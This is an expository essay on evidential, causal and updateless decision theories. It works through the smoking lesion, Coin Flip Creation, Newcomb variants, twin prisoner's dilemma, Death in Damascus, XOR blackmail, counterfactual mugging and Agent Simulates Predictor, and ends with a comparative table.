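If an agent conditions on its own output as a mathematical fact, the hidden cause might also be mathematical. The same LessWrong participant looked for a logical fact that influences both an agent's decision and something that ought to be unrelated to it. Such a case would distinguish evidential theories from causal theories that also apply to mathematics, because an evidential agent would treat its decision as evidence about the other thing, while the causal theory would cut the connection.

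The participant's best attempt started from a law of physics that affects both whether someone chews gum and how many planets there are. The unknown logical fact was this law's weight in the Solomonoff prior, which assigns higher probability to simpler descriptions of the world. The participant decided that the attempt failed. The law could influence gum-chewing through how brains evolved, and therefore through people's desires and impulses, but once the agent knows enough about its own thinking, its decision should give no further evidence about the law.

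The same defence works for more ordinary mathematical facts. Suppose a program smokes if a certain 400-digit number is prime, and the number also determines something else that affects the program's utility. The program has to test the number before it can act on the result, so its action gives no further evidence about whether the number is prime.

The defence is weaker if the agent can't learn the logical fact that affects its decision. Eisenstat's counterexample on proof length may be such a case. The consistency of Peano arithmetic determines what action 1 yields, and it also affects whether the agent takes action 1, because an inconsistent system would prove that action 1 is best. The agent can't prove that the system is consistent, so it can't remove the connection by checking. The search for a logical fact that acts as a common cause may therefore have already succeeded, although almost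 nobody doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### A coin that writes the code

In *Did EDT get it right all along* (2017), Treutlein considers a cause that acts directly on the agent's decision algorithm. In his Coin Flip Creation problem, a perfectly reliable being called Omega offers the agent the two boxes from Newcomb's problem and reveals that it tossed a coin before creating the agent. If the coin landed heads, Omega put a million dollars in the opaque box and made an agent that would take only that box in this situation. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and made an agent that would take both. Omega doesn't say whether it did this by installing EDT or CDT, by adding a single rule to an otherwise ordinary mind, or in some other way.

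EDT takes one box, because the coin must have landed heads for anyone who does so, and they will find the million. CDT and FDT take both, because no choice can affect the coin, and the coin isn't a copy of anyone's algorithm. Treutlein thinks EDT is right. He thinks the problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with the coin in place of the lesion, and hopes that people who want Susan to smoke will still want to take one box here. In his view, an agent whose act would still give it evidence should use that evidence.

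He proposes a second version in which Omega tosses the coin and builds the agent as before, but then simulates the agent's decision and fills the box accordingly. He expects UDT to take one box in this version even if it took both in the first. The correlation between choices and payoffs is the same in both versions, so he finds this difference hard to justify.

One commenter objected with a story about three teachers, one of CDT, one of EDT and one of a logical theory like FDT. Omega makes six children, three of the kind it makes when a coin lands heads and three of the kind it makes on tails, and each teacher gets one of each kind. Whatever the teachers say, the heads children take one box and get a million dollars, and the tails children take both and get a thousand. Each teacher's pupils average $500,500. The EDT teacher's successful pupil got the million because of the coin, since the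 other pupil learned the same theory and still took both boxes.

Treutlein replied that Omega could have ensured that the tails children would never find EDT convincing, and joked that the commenter's resistance to his argument might be a sign of living in the tails world. Such an intervention would restore the correlation, but it wouldn't help a teacher or programmer decide which theory to choose. *No, EDT did not get it right all along* concludes that Coin Flip Creation isn't a proper decision problem. In Newcomb's problem, it makes sense to ask which procedure is best to run, because the predictor responds to the procedure. In Coin Flip Creation, the coin has already determined the procedure. Another commenter imagined an agent called Bob who always takes one box. Omega can't put Bob in the tails branch without turning him into someone else.

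Versions of UDT may give different answers to the problem. One commenter pointed out that a proof-searching agent could prove from the description that taking one box implies finding the million, and it acts on proofs of this kind. It would take one box if it cared only about its own money. If it cared equally about whoever Omega created in the other branch, it would be indifferent, since one branch always contains a million and the other a thousand. FDT uses an intervention instead of this proof and takes both boxes.

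Nesov explained the first result by saying that an agent "chooses" which world it will exist in. If its algorithm takes one box, Omega excludes it from the tails world and puts a different agent there. Treutlein saw that the same reasoning could apply to the smoking lesion, where a UDT agent that refrains from smoking might make it more likely that agents with its algorithm exist in worlds without the lesion. He thought that if UDT counted this as an effect of the agent's choice, it might become an updateless form of EDT.

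The teachers' story seems decisive against using Coin Flip Creation to rank decision theories, since no choice of theory raises the average payoff. The same objection applies to using the smoking lesion against EDT, if the lesion chooses the decision algorithm in the same way. Treutlein likewise guessed that the smoking lesion, once specified precisely, "ceases to be an argument against EDT".

### Learning one's code from one's action

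In Coin Flip Creation, an agent can infer from its action what kind of program it is. Jessica Taylor uses this inference to explain in general what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she describes a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. But at the time, the robot thought it could have taken action Y. If it imagines a world in which A returned Y, that world is mathematically impossible.

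One of Taylor's two alternatives is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can compare its options using conditional statements, as proof-searching agents do. Once it knows what it did, every conditional statement about the action it didn't take is trivially true. She thinks this makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because an observer with more computing power may already know that the rejected action was impossible.

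Taylor came to prefer her other alternative, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken action Y, its policy would have been different, and no program has two policies. So its source code would have been some other program, B, and the robot would not have seen A when it looked. Nothing in this counterfactual world is logically impossible. She accepts that this view conflicts with the usual assumption that what an agent has seen so far can't depend on what it does next. The past would also have been different, because the programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so.

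Taylor concludes that an agent using this approach doesn't need the diagonal step to avoid spurious proofs, which is an advantage over proof-searching agents. A proof that A returns X is harmless because it implies nothing about an agent that takes action Y and therefore has different code.

But Taylor's approach brings the lesion problem back. Christiano's agent could smoke because it held its code fixed, so neither act gave it further evidence about what had shaped that code. Under Taylor's approach, if the agent supposes that it refrains, it must also suppose that it has different code, which may have a different cause. The agent that finds a 10 for smoking in its utility function gives the lesion a probability of 0.8. Smoking fits the code it has read and is worth −64. If it refrains, its code must be something else, perhaps the code of an agent that assigns 0 to smoking. Only 20% of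 agents with that code have the lesion, so refraining is worth −26. The agent therefore refrains, for the same bad reason as the EDT agent with no self-knowledge.

Taylor noticed the similarity and expected her approach to have much in common with EDT, because both treat what kind of agent you are as depending on your policy. She wasn't sure how to analyse the smoking lesion in these terms.

The answer depends on which alternative code the agent imagines. One commenter suggested code identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. If the lesion has nothing to do with such exceptions, its probability stays at 0.8 and refraining is worth −74, so the agent smokes. In general, it smokes whenever the lesion's probability given the alternative code is above 0.675. Taylor accepts that her theory doesn't yet determine what the alternative is. The commenter's suggestion gives the right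 answer for Susan only because it assumes that the exception appeared without any change in the lesion, which is the same assumption CDT makes about the act.

Demski also objected that an agent could choose an action because of rewards that exist only in a world it imagines. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and has learned from long experience that left yields 10 and right yields 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a program that would go right despite that experience. Such a program may be most likely to exist in a very different world, perhaps one where going right yields 100, so the agent could go right even though it would get only 5.

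Taylor replied that the usual approach is stranger, because it requires imagining that a program known to maximise utility picks the worse option. If we learn that an agent went right, she argued, it is more reasonable to conclude that it wasn't simply maximising the utility we had in mind. Demski answered by imagining a family of programs that usually go left but go right whenever they have gone right less than, say, a tenth of the time. If even one of these programs belongs to a world with high enough rewards, the real agent will keep imitating it and never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. After Taylor's replies he found her approach more plausible than he had at first, but he still expected it to fail for this reason.

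## How the inference fares in Newcomb's problem, blackmail and other cases

An agent chooses correctly in the smoking lesion problem if it knows its code, has not yet worked out what the code returns, and conditions on each possible output. It can use the same method in any other decision problem. How well the agent does depends on what its output is still evidence about and whether acting on that evidence leaves it better off.

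### Newcomb's problem

Eells's metatickle defence lets an EDT agent smoke, but it also makes the agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Some fact about the agent causes both her choice and the prediction. Khan explains that, as with the lesion, this common cause affects her act only through her beliefs and desires. She knows what these are, so her act gives her no further evidence about the cause or about what is in the opaque box, and two-boxing looks $1,000 better to her. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she can expect $11,000, while an agent who takes only the opaque box can expect $990,000.

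The trouble is that Susan's lesion influences her choice only by giving her a desire to smoke, whereas a predictor works out what the agent's beliefs and desires lead to. The agent can know her beliefs and desires in full without yet knowing what follows from them. Until then, supposing that she takes one box makes it more likely that the predictor reached the same answer and filled the box. Khan notes that Eells also assumed that the common cause does not affect the agent's decision rule. That is reasonable for a gene, but a predictor can apply the rule to forecast the choice without changing the rule.

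The metatickle does screen off the act if it includes the outcome of the agent's deliberation, but this creates a different problem. A LessWrong participant described an agent that introspects to learn whether it is a one-boxer, infers what is in the box, and is then in much the same position as someone who has looked inside. Another participant replied that the prediction depends on the final decision, so noticing an inclination does not settle the contents. The reply seems right until the agent is certain of her final decision, and by then she has no options left to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly describe metatickles and ratification as ways of pushing the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero, which removes that option from EDT's comparison.

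Even on the metatickle account, deliberation does not reliably end in two-boxing. One-boxing looks better whenever the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Suppose that this gap is 0.98 when the agent is undecided and closes smoothly as she becomes certain, for example as 3.92*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability of taking both boxes. In Skyrms's model, an undecided agent then settles at about a 1 in 3,900 chance of two-boxing. She decides firmly on both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure of taking them. Huttegger adds that if deliberation leaves the two conditional probabilities unchanged, it almost always ends in one-boxing. He regards this as contrary to the idea of a metatickle, and his own models restore two-boxing by changing how the agent learns about herself.

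An agent that knows its program S and its input X, but not what S returns, can learn from the text of S about whatever shaped that text, such as a lesion. It does not know what other people have computed from the text, because it has not done that computation itself. In Newcomb's problem, the probability it assigns to the box being full therefore still depends on whether S returns "one box" or "two boxes". If S returns "one box", a predictor who ran S has probably filled the box, so the agent compares an expected $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, and takes one.

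Suppose instead that the predictor never runs S but fills the box for any agent with more than 10,000 lines of code, because such agents have usually taken one box. The agent can count its own lines, so it knows what is in the box whatever S returns, and it now takes both boxes. This policy loses it no money, because the predictor would have done the same if the agent took only one. The method thus distinguishes a real forecast from a lesion-like correlation without a causal graph. It can still find evidence that doesn't help the agent. In Coin Flip Creation, the agent's output is evidence about the coin, although no choice of program would raise the average payoff.

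It also matters that the agent conditions on what S returns, not on its physical act. Suppose the predictor always knows what S returns, but one time in a billion a hardware fault makes the agent take both boxes after S has returned "one box". If the agent is nearly certain that S returns "one box", then taking both boxes is mostly a sign of a fault, and in those cases the box is full. If the agent conditions on its act, two-boxing looks better once faults account for more than 99.9% of the probability of two-boxing. This happens when the agent's probability that S returns "both boxes" falls below about one in a trillion. Conditioning on the output avoids this problem because a hardware fault does not change what S returns.

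### Twins and Death in Damascus

The link also holds in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a deterministic program with the same input. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that knows S still does not know what its twin will do, since the twin's move is S's output too. The agent gets 2 given that S returns "cooperate" and 1 given that S returns "defect", so it cooperates. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to the twin's cooperation. It expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects.

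The twin need not be perfect. If it matches the agent's move with probability *m*, whichever move that is, cooperating is worth 2*m* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*m*, so cooperating is better when *m* is above 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate at 90%, where the values are 1.8 and 1.2.

The link depends on the two programs still being alike. If one twin sees a light that means "the other has already chosen", the twins have different inputs, and the agent needs a reason to think S treats both inputs the same way. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that a programmer who can alter one copy after the copying should make it defect, because the change does not affect the other copy. Before the copying, even a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, since both copies would inherit the change. It would refuse to do so after the copying, because it ignores that its twin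 is about to make the same decision.

In another problem, Death in Damascus, the agent can't avoid dying, but she can save money by treating her choice as evidence of where Death will be. Death has perfectly predicted which city she will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. Conditional on staying she dies, and conditional on fleeing she dies $1,000 poorer, so an EDT agent stays. An agent who treats Death's location as independent of her choice finds that whichever city she expects to be in, the other looks safer. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent who follows Joyce's procedure for deliberation ends up staying with probability 50.05% and fleeing with probability 49.95%, and she dies either way.

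Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Choosing the city by coin flip gives her a 50% chance of survival, which is worth $499,499 after subtracting the price of the coin and the average cost of travel, so an EDT agent buys the coin. The CDT agent declines because she calculates as though she already had about an even chance of surviving without it. This is a strong case against screening off a real predictor.

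Death in Damascus also limits the reconciliation of EDT with CDT. Khan finds that Huttegger's method gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem however the tickle operates during deliberation, but that in Death in Damascus the answer can depend on how it operates. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* raises a related objection to Eells, that even if deliberation makes acts uninformative, it need not lead to the right act unless that act is best in every state. In Death in Damascus, neither city is best in every state.

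### XOR blackmail

So far the agent has done well by conditioning on its output. XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, shows how this can cost it money. (XOR means "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which have a probability of 0.01 and would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of the statements "you have termites" and "you will pay me" is true. The letter explains all this.

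*Termite dilemma* describes the same problem and includes Yudkowsky's objection that it is not blackmail in the usual sense, because the predictor did not put the termites there and is not threatening to do anything.

The owner's policy has no effect on the termites, but it determines when she gets the letter:

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
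| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, loses nothing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

A policy of paying costs $990 more on average than a policy of refusing. Yet an EDT agent who has read the letter pays, because if the letter is true, paying means that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means that she has them and loses $1,000,000.

Self-knowledge does not help her. In the smoking lesion problem, the hidden cause influenced the act, and the agent could find that influence in her desires or code. Here, termites have no influence on whether she pays. The two become correlated only when the letter arrives, because the letter depends on both. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she would pay. After she reads the letter, her probability of termites is still 0.01, but it is now 0 given that she pays and 1 given that she refuses. No fact about her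 desires or the text of her code changes these two conditional probabilities.

Ratification also fails, because the letter concerns what she does, not what she decides. Even if she supposes that she has decided to pay, refusing would still mean that her house has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop an EDT agent from paying is to make her certain in advance that she won't, in which case someone else has had to find the right answer for her.

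Before anyone gets a letter, people who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse, and only those who would pay give money away. An EDT agent could object that among people holding the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. That comparison is accurate, but it results from how the predictor chose the recipients. He sends the letter to 99% of those who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse.

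The remedy is to compare the policies before conditioning on the letter. UDT then refuses to pay, because the probability of termites is 0.01 under either policy. Updateless EDT also refuses, without using logical counterfactuals. CDT refuses too, because paying doesn't remove termites, but its reasoning assumes that the perfect predictor would have been wrong if the agent had paid. An FDT agent who finds termites and a letter reasons that if she were someone who pays, the letter would not have come and the termites would still be there.

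The mistake costs much more in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has its source code sends a similar message and asks for $100 million. On average, a policy of paying loses $100.2 million and a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news. They argue that his own example, Newcomb's problem, does not show this, because FDT and another rival theory also recommend taking only one box. XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge better, since paying the $1,000 gives the owner good news about her house but does not change its condition.

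### Counterfactual mugging

In XOR blackmail the agent's act is evidence about the world she is in. In counterfactual mugging, which Nesov proposed in 2009, it is evidence about a world that she has already ruled out. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's program for this problem, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent starts with $100. The possible final balances are:

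| Output on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Keep $100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

UDT gives the $100. The prediction need not be very good, because giving is better on average if it makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict giving.

An EDT agent that has seen heads refuses to pay, because paying would leave it with 0 and refusing leaves it with 100. Knowing its own code makes no difference. Its output is still good evidence about what Omega predicted, but Omega uses the prediction only after tails, and the agent now assigns tails a probability of zero. The same agent would have committed to paying if asked before the toss.

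For an agent that cares only about the world it finds itself in, giving up $100 after the coin has landed heads is a waste. UDT's answer depends on still giving weight to the run in which the coin landed tails. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this easier to accept with a card game in which the similar choice is what most people would call keeping a secret. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then estimates the probability *p* that her card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will be certain that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, *p* is 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. When Alice hides a low card, she therefore accepts a 25-cent loss she could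 have avoided, because the same policy saves her 75 cents when her card is high.

*Embedded Agency* also notes that this approach makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation it might face. This is easy for Alice because her game has two cards. An agent that meets a problem it had never imagined has no earlier calculation to use.

### When the agent has seen the box

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem removes the evidence more obviously. An EDT agent in front of a full box compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes, because its act is no evidence about contents it can already see. UDT leaves the $1,000, since that policy usually leads the predictor to fill the box.

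According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in this problem. If the predictor foresees the blindfold, the agent faces the ordinary version, where it takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold it expects $11,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to look.

Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as the same problem, shows that self-knowledge can harm an agent. A driver finds the agent dying in a desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival in the city. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. An EDT agent that can work out what it will do in the city knows that it will keep the money, so it can't honestly promise to pay. The driver will almost certainly leave it in the desert. An agent that understood itself less well might promise sincerely, get the lift, and then discover that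 it had no reason to pay.

Blackmail with a real threat works the same way. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once the program is running, EDT and CDT agents both pay. UDT refuses, so a perfect predictor would never have started the program. If the blackmailer sometimes runs it by mistake against agents that refuse, refusing is still the better policy as long as she does so less than 0.1% of the time. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, although an unlucky agent still loses the full $1,000,000.

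### Agent Simulates Predictor

UDT solves the transparent version by choosing a policy without conditioning on what it sees. This does not help an agent that learns the prediction by calculation. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed such a problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, in 2010, and Slepnev published it on LessWrong the following year. The predictor can reason about the agent's code only briefly, while the agent has far more computing power and can run the predictor's whole calculation before choosing.

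Suppose a proof-searching agent simulates the predictor. If it finds that she filled the opaque box, it can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If it finds that she left the box empty, the figures are $0 and $1,000. Two-boxing pays more in either case, so the agent takes both boxes. This argument is short enough for the predictor to work out without running the agent, so she leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not simulate her would have conditioned on its own output, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

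The agent knew its code and left its own output open, as the method requires. But it had worked out the prediction, which depended on that output. Knowing the prediction screens off the act from the box's contents, just as looking inside the box would. Choosing a policy does not prevent this, because a policy assigns actions to inputs. The prediction is a logical fact rather than an input, and UDT is free to use logical facts.

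LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists a post on whether the problem is fair. It seems fair by the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, since the payoff depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Another defence of two-boxing comes from the discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. In the formal models there, the agent's proof system does not establish that the predictor's system is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor's forecasts are reliable, and one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. However, the agent's system proves that one-boxing yields nothing and does not prove that it yields a million. An agent that merely doubted the predictor should have been unable to prove either.

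The proposed remedy is for the agent to decide early. In a discussion of his diagonal step, Nesov suggested extending it so that during a short initial search the agent cannot find out what the predictor does. The agent may still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor expects it to. If it finds that proof, it takes one box and stops. Stopping early also makes its decision simple enough for the predictor to work out in the time she has. A commenter objected that an agent that lists all proofs up to some length must eventually find the one that traces the predictor's calculation step by step. Nesov answered that the agent decides before it reaches that proof.

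This works only if the conditional has a short enough proof, which neither the agent nor the predictor can guarantee alone, because each is reasoning about the other. The agent must also know when to stop, so before it runs the predictor's calculation, it needs some idea of how long that calculation takes. Stopping early as a general habit would lead to worse decisions. An agent betting on whether a 400-digit number is prime, for example, should finish the calculation first. The agent would therefore need to recognise in advance which calculations will reveal a forecast of its own output, and Nesov left open whether an agent could do this well.

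The table below compares a UDT agent that chooses a whole policy with an EDT agent that knows its own code but has not worked out the code's output.

| Case | What the agent must know | Does the act stay informative? | EDT with self-knowledge | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Its code, and that the lesion works only through it | No | Smokes | Smokes |
| Newcomb's problem | That the predictor worked out what its code returns | Yes, about the opaque box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
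| Twin prisoner's dilemma | That the other player has the same code and input | Yes, about the other player's move | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Death in Damascus | That Death has predicted its choice | Yes, about where Death will be | Stays | Stays |
| XOR blackmail | That the letter is true | Yes, about the termites | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | How the coin landed, and how Omega decides | Only about a world it has ruled out | Keeps the $100 | Gives the $100 |
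| Transparent boxes | That the large box is full | No | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | The result of the predictor's calculation | No | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes, unless it decides before doing the calculation |
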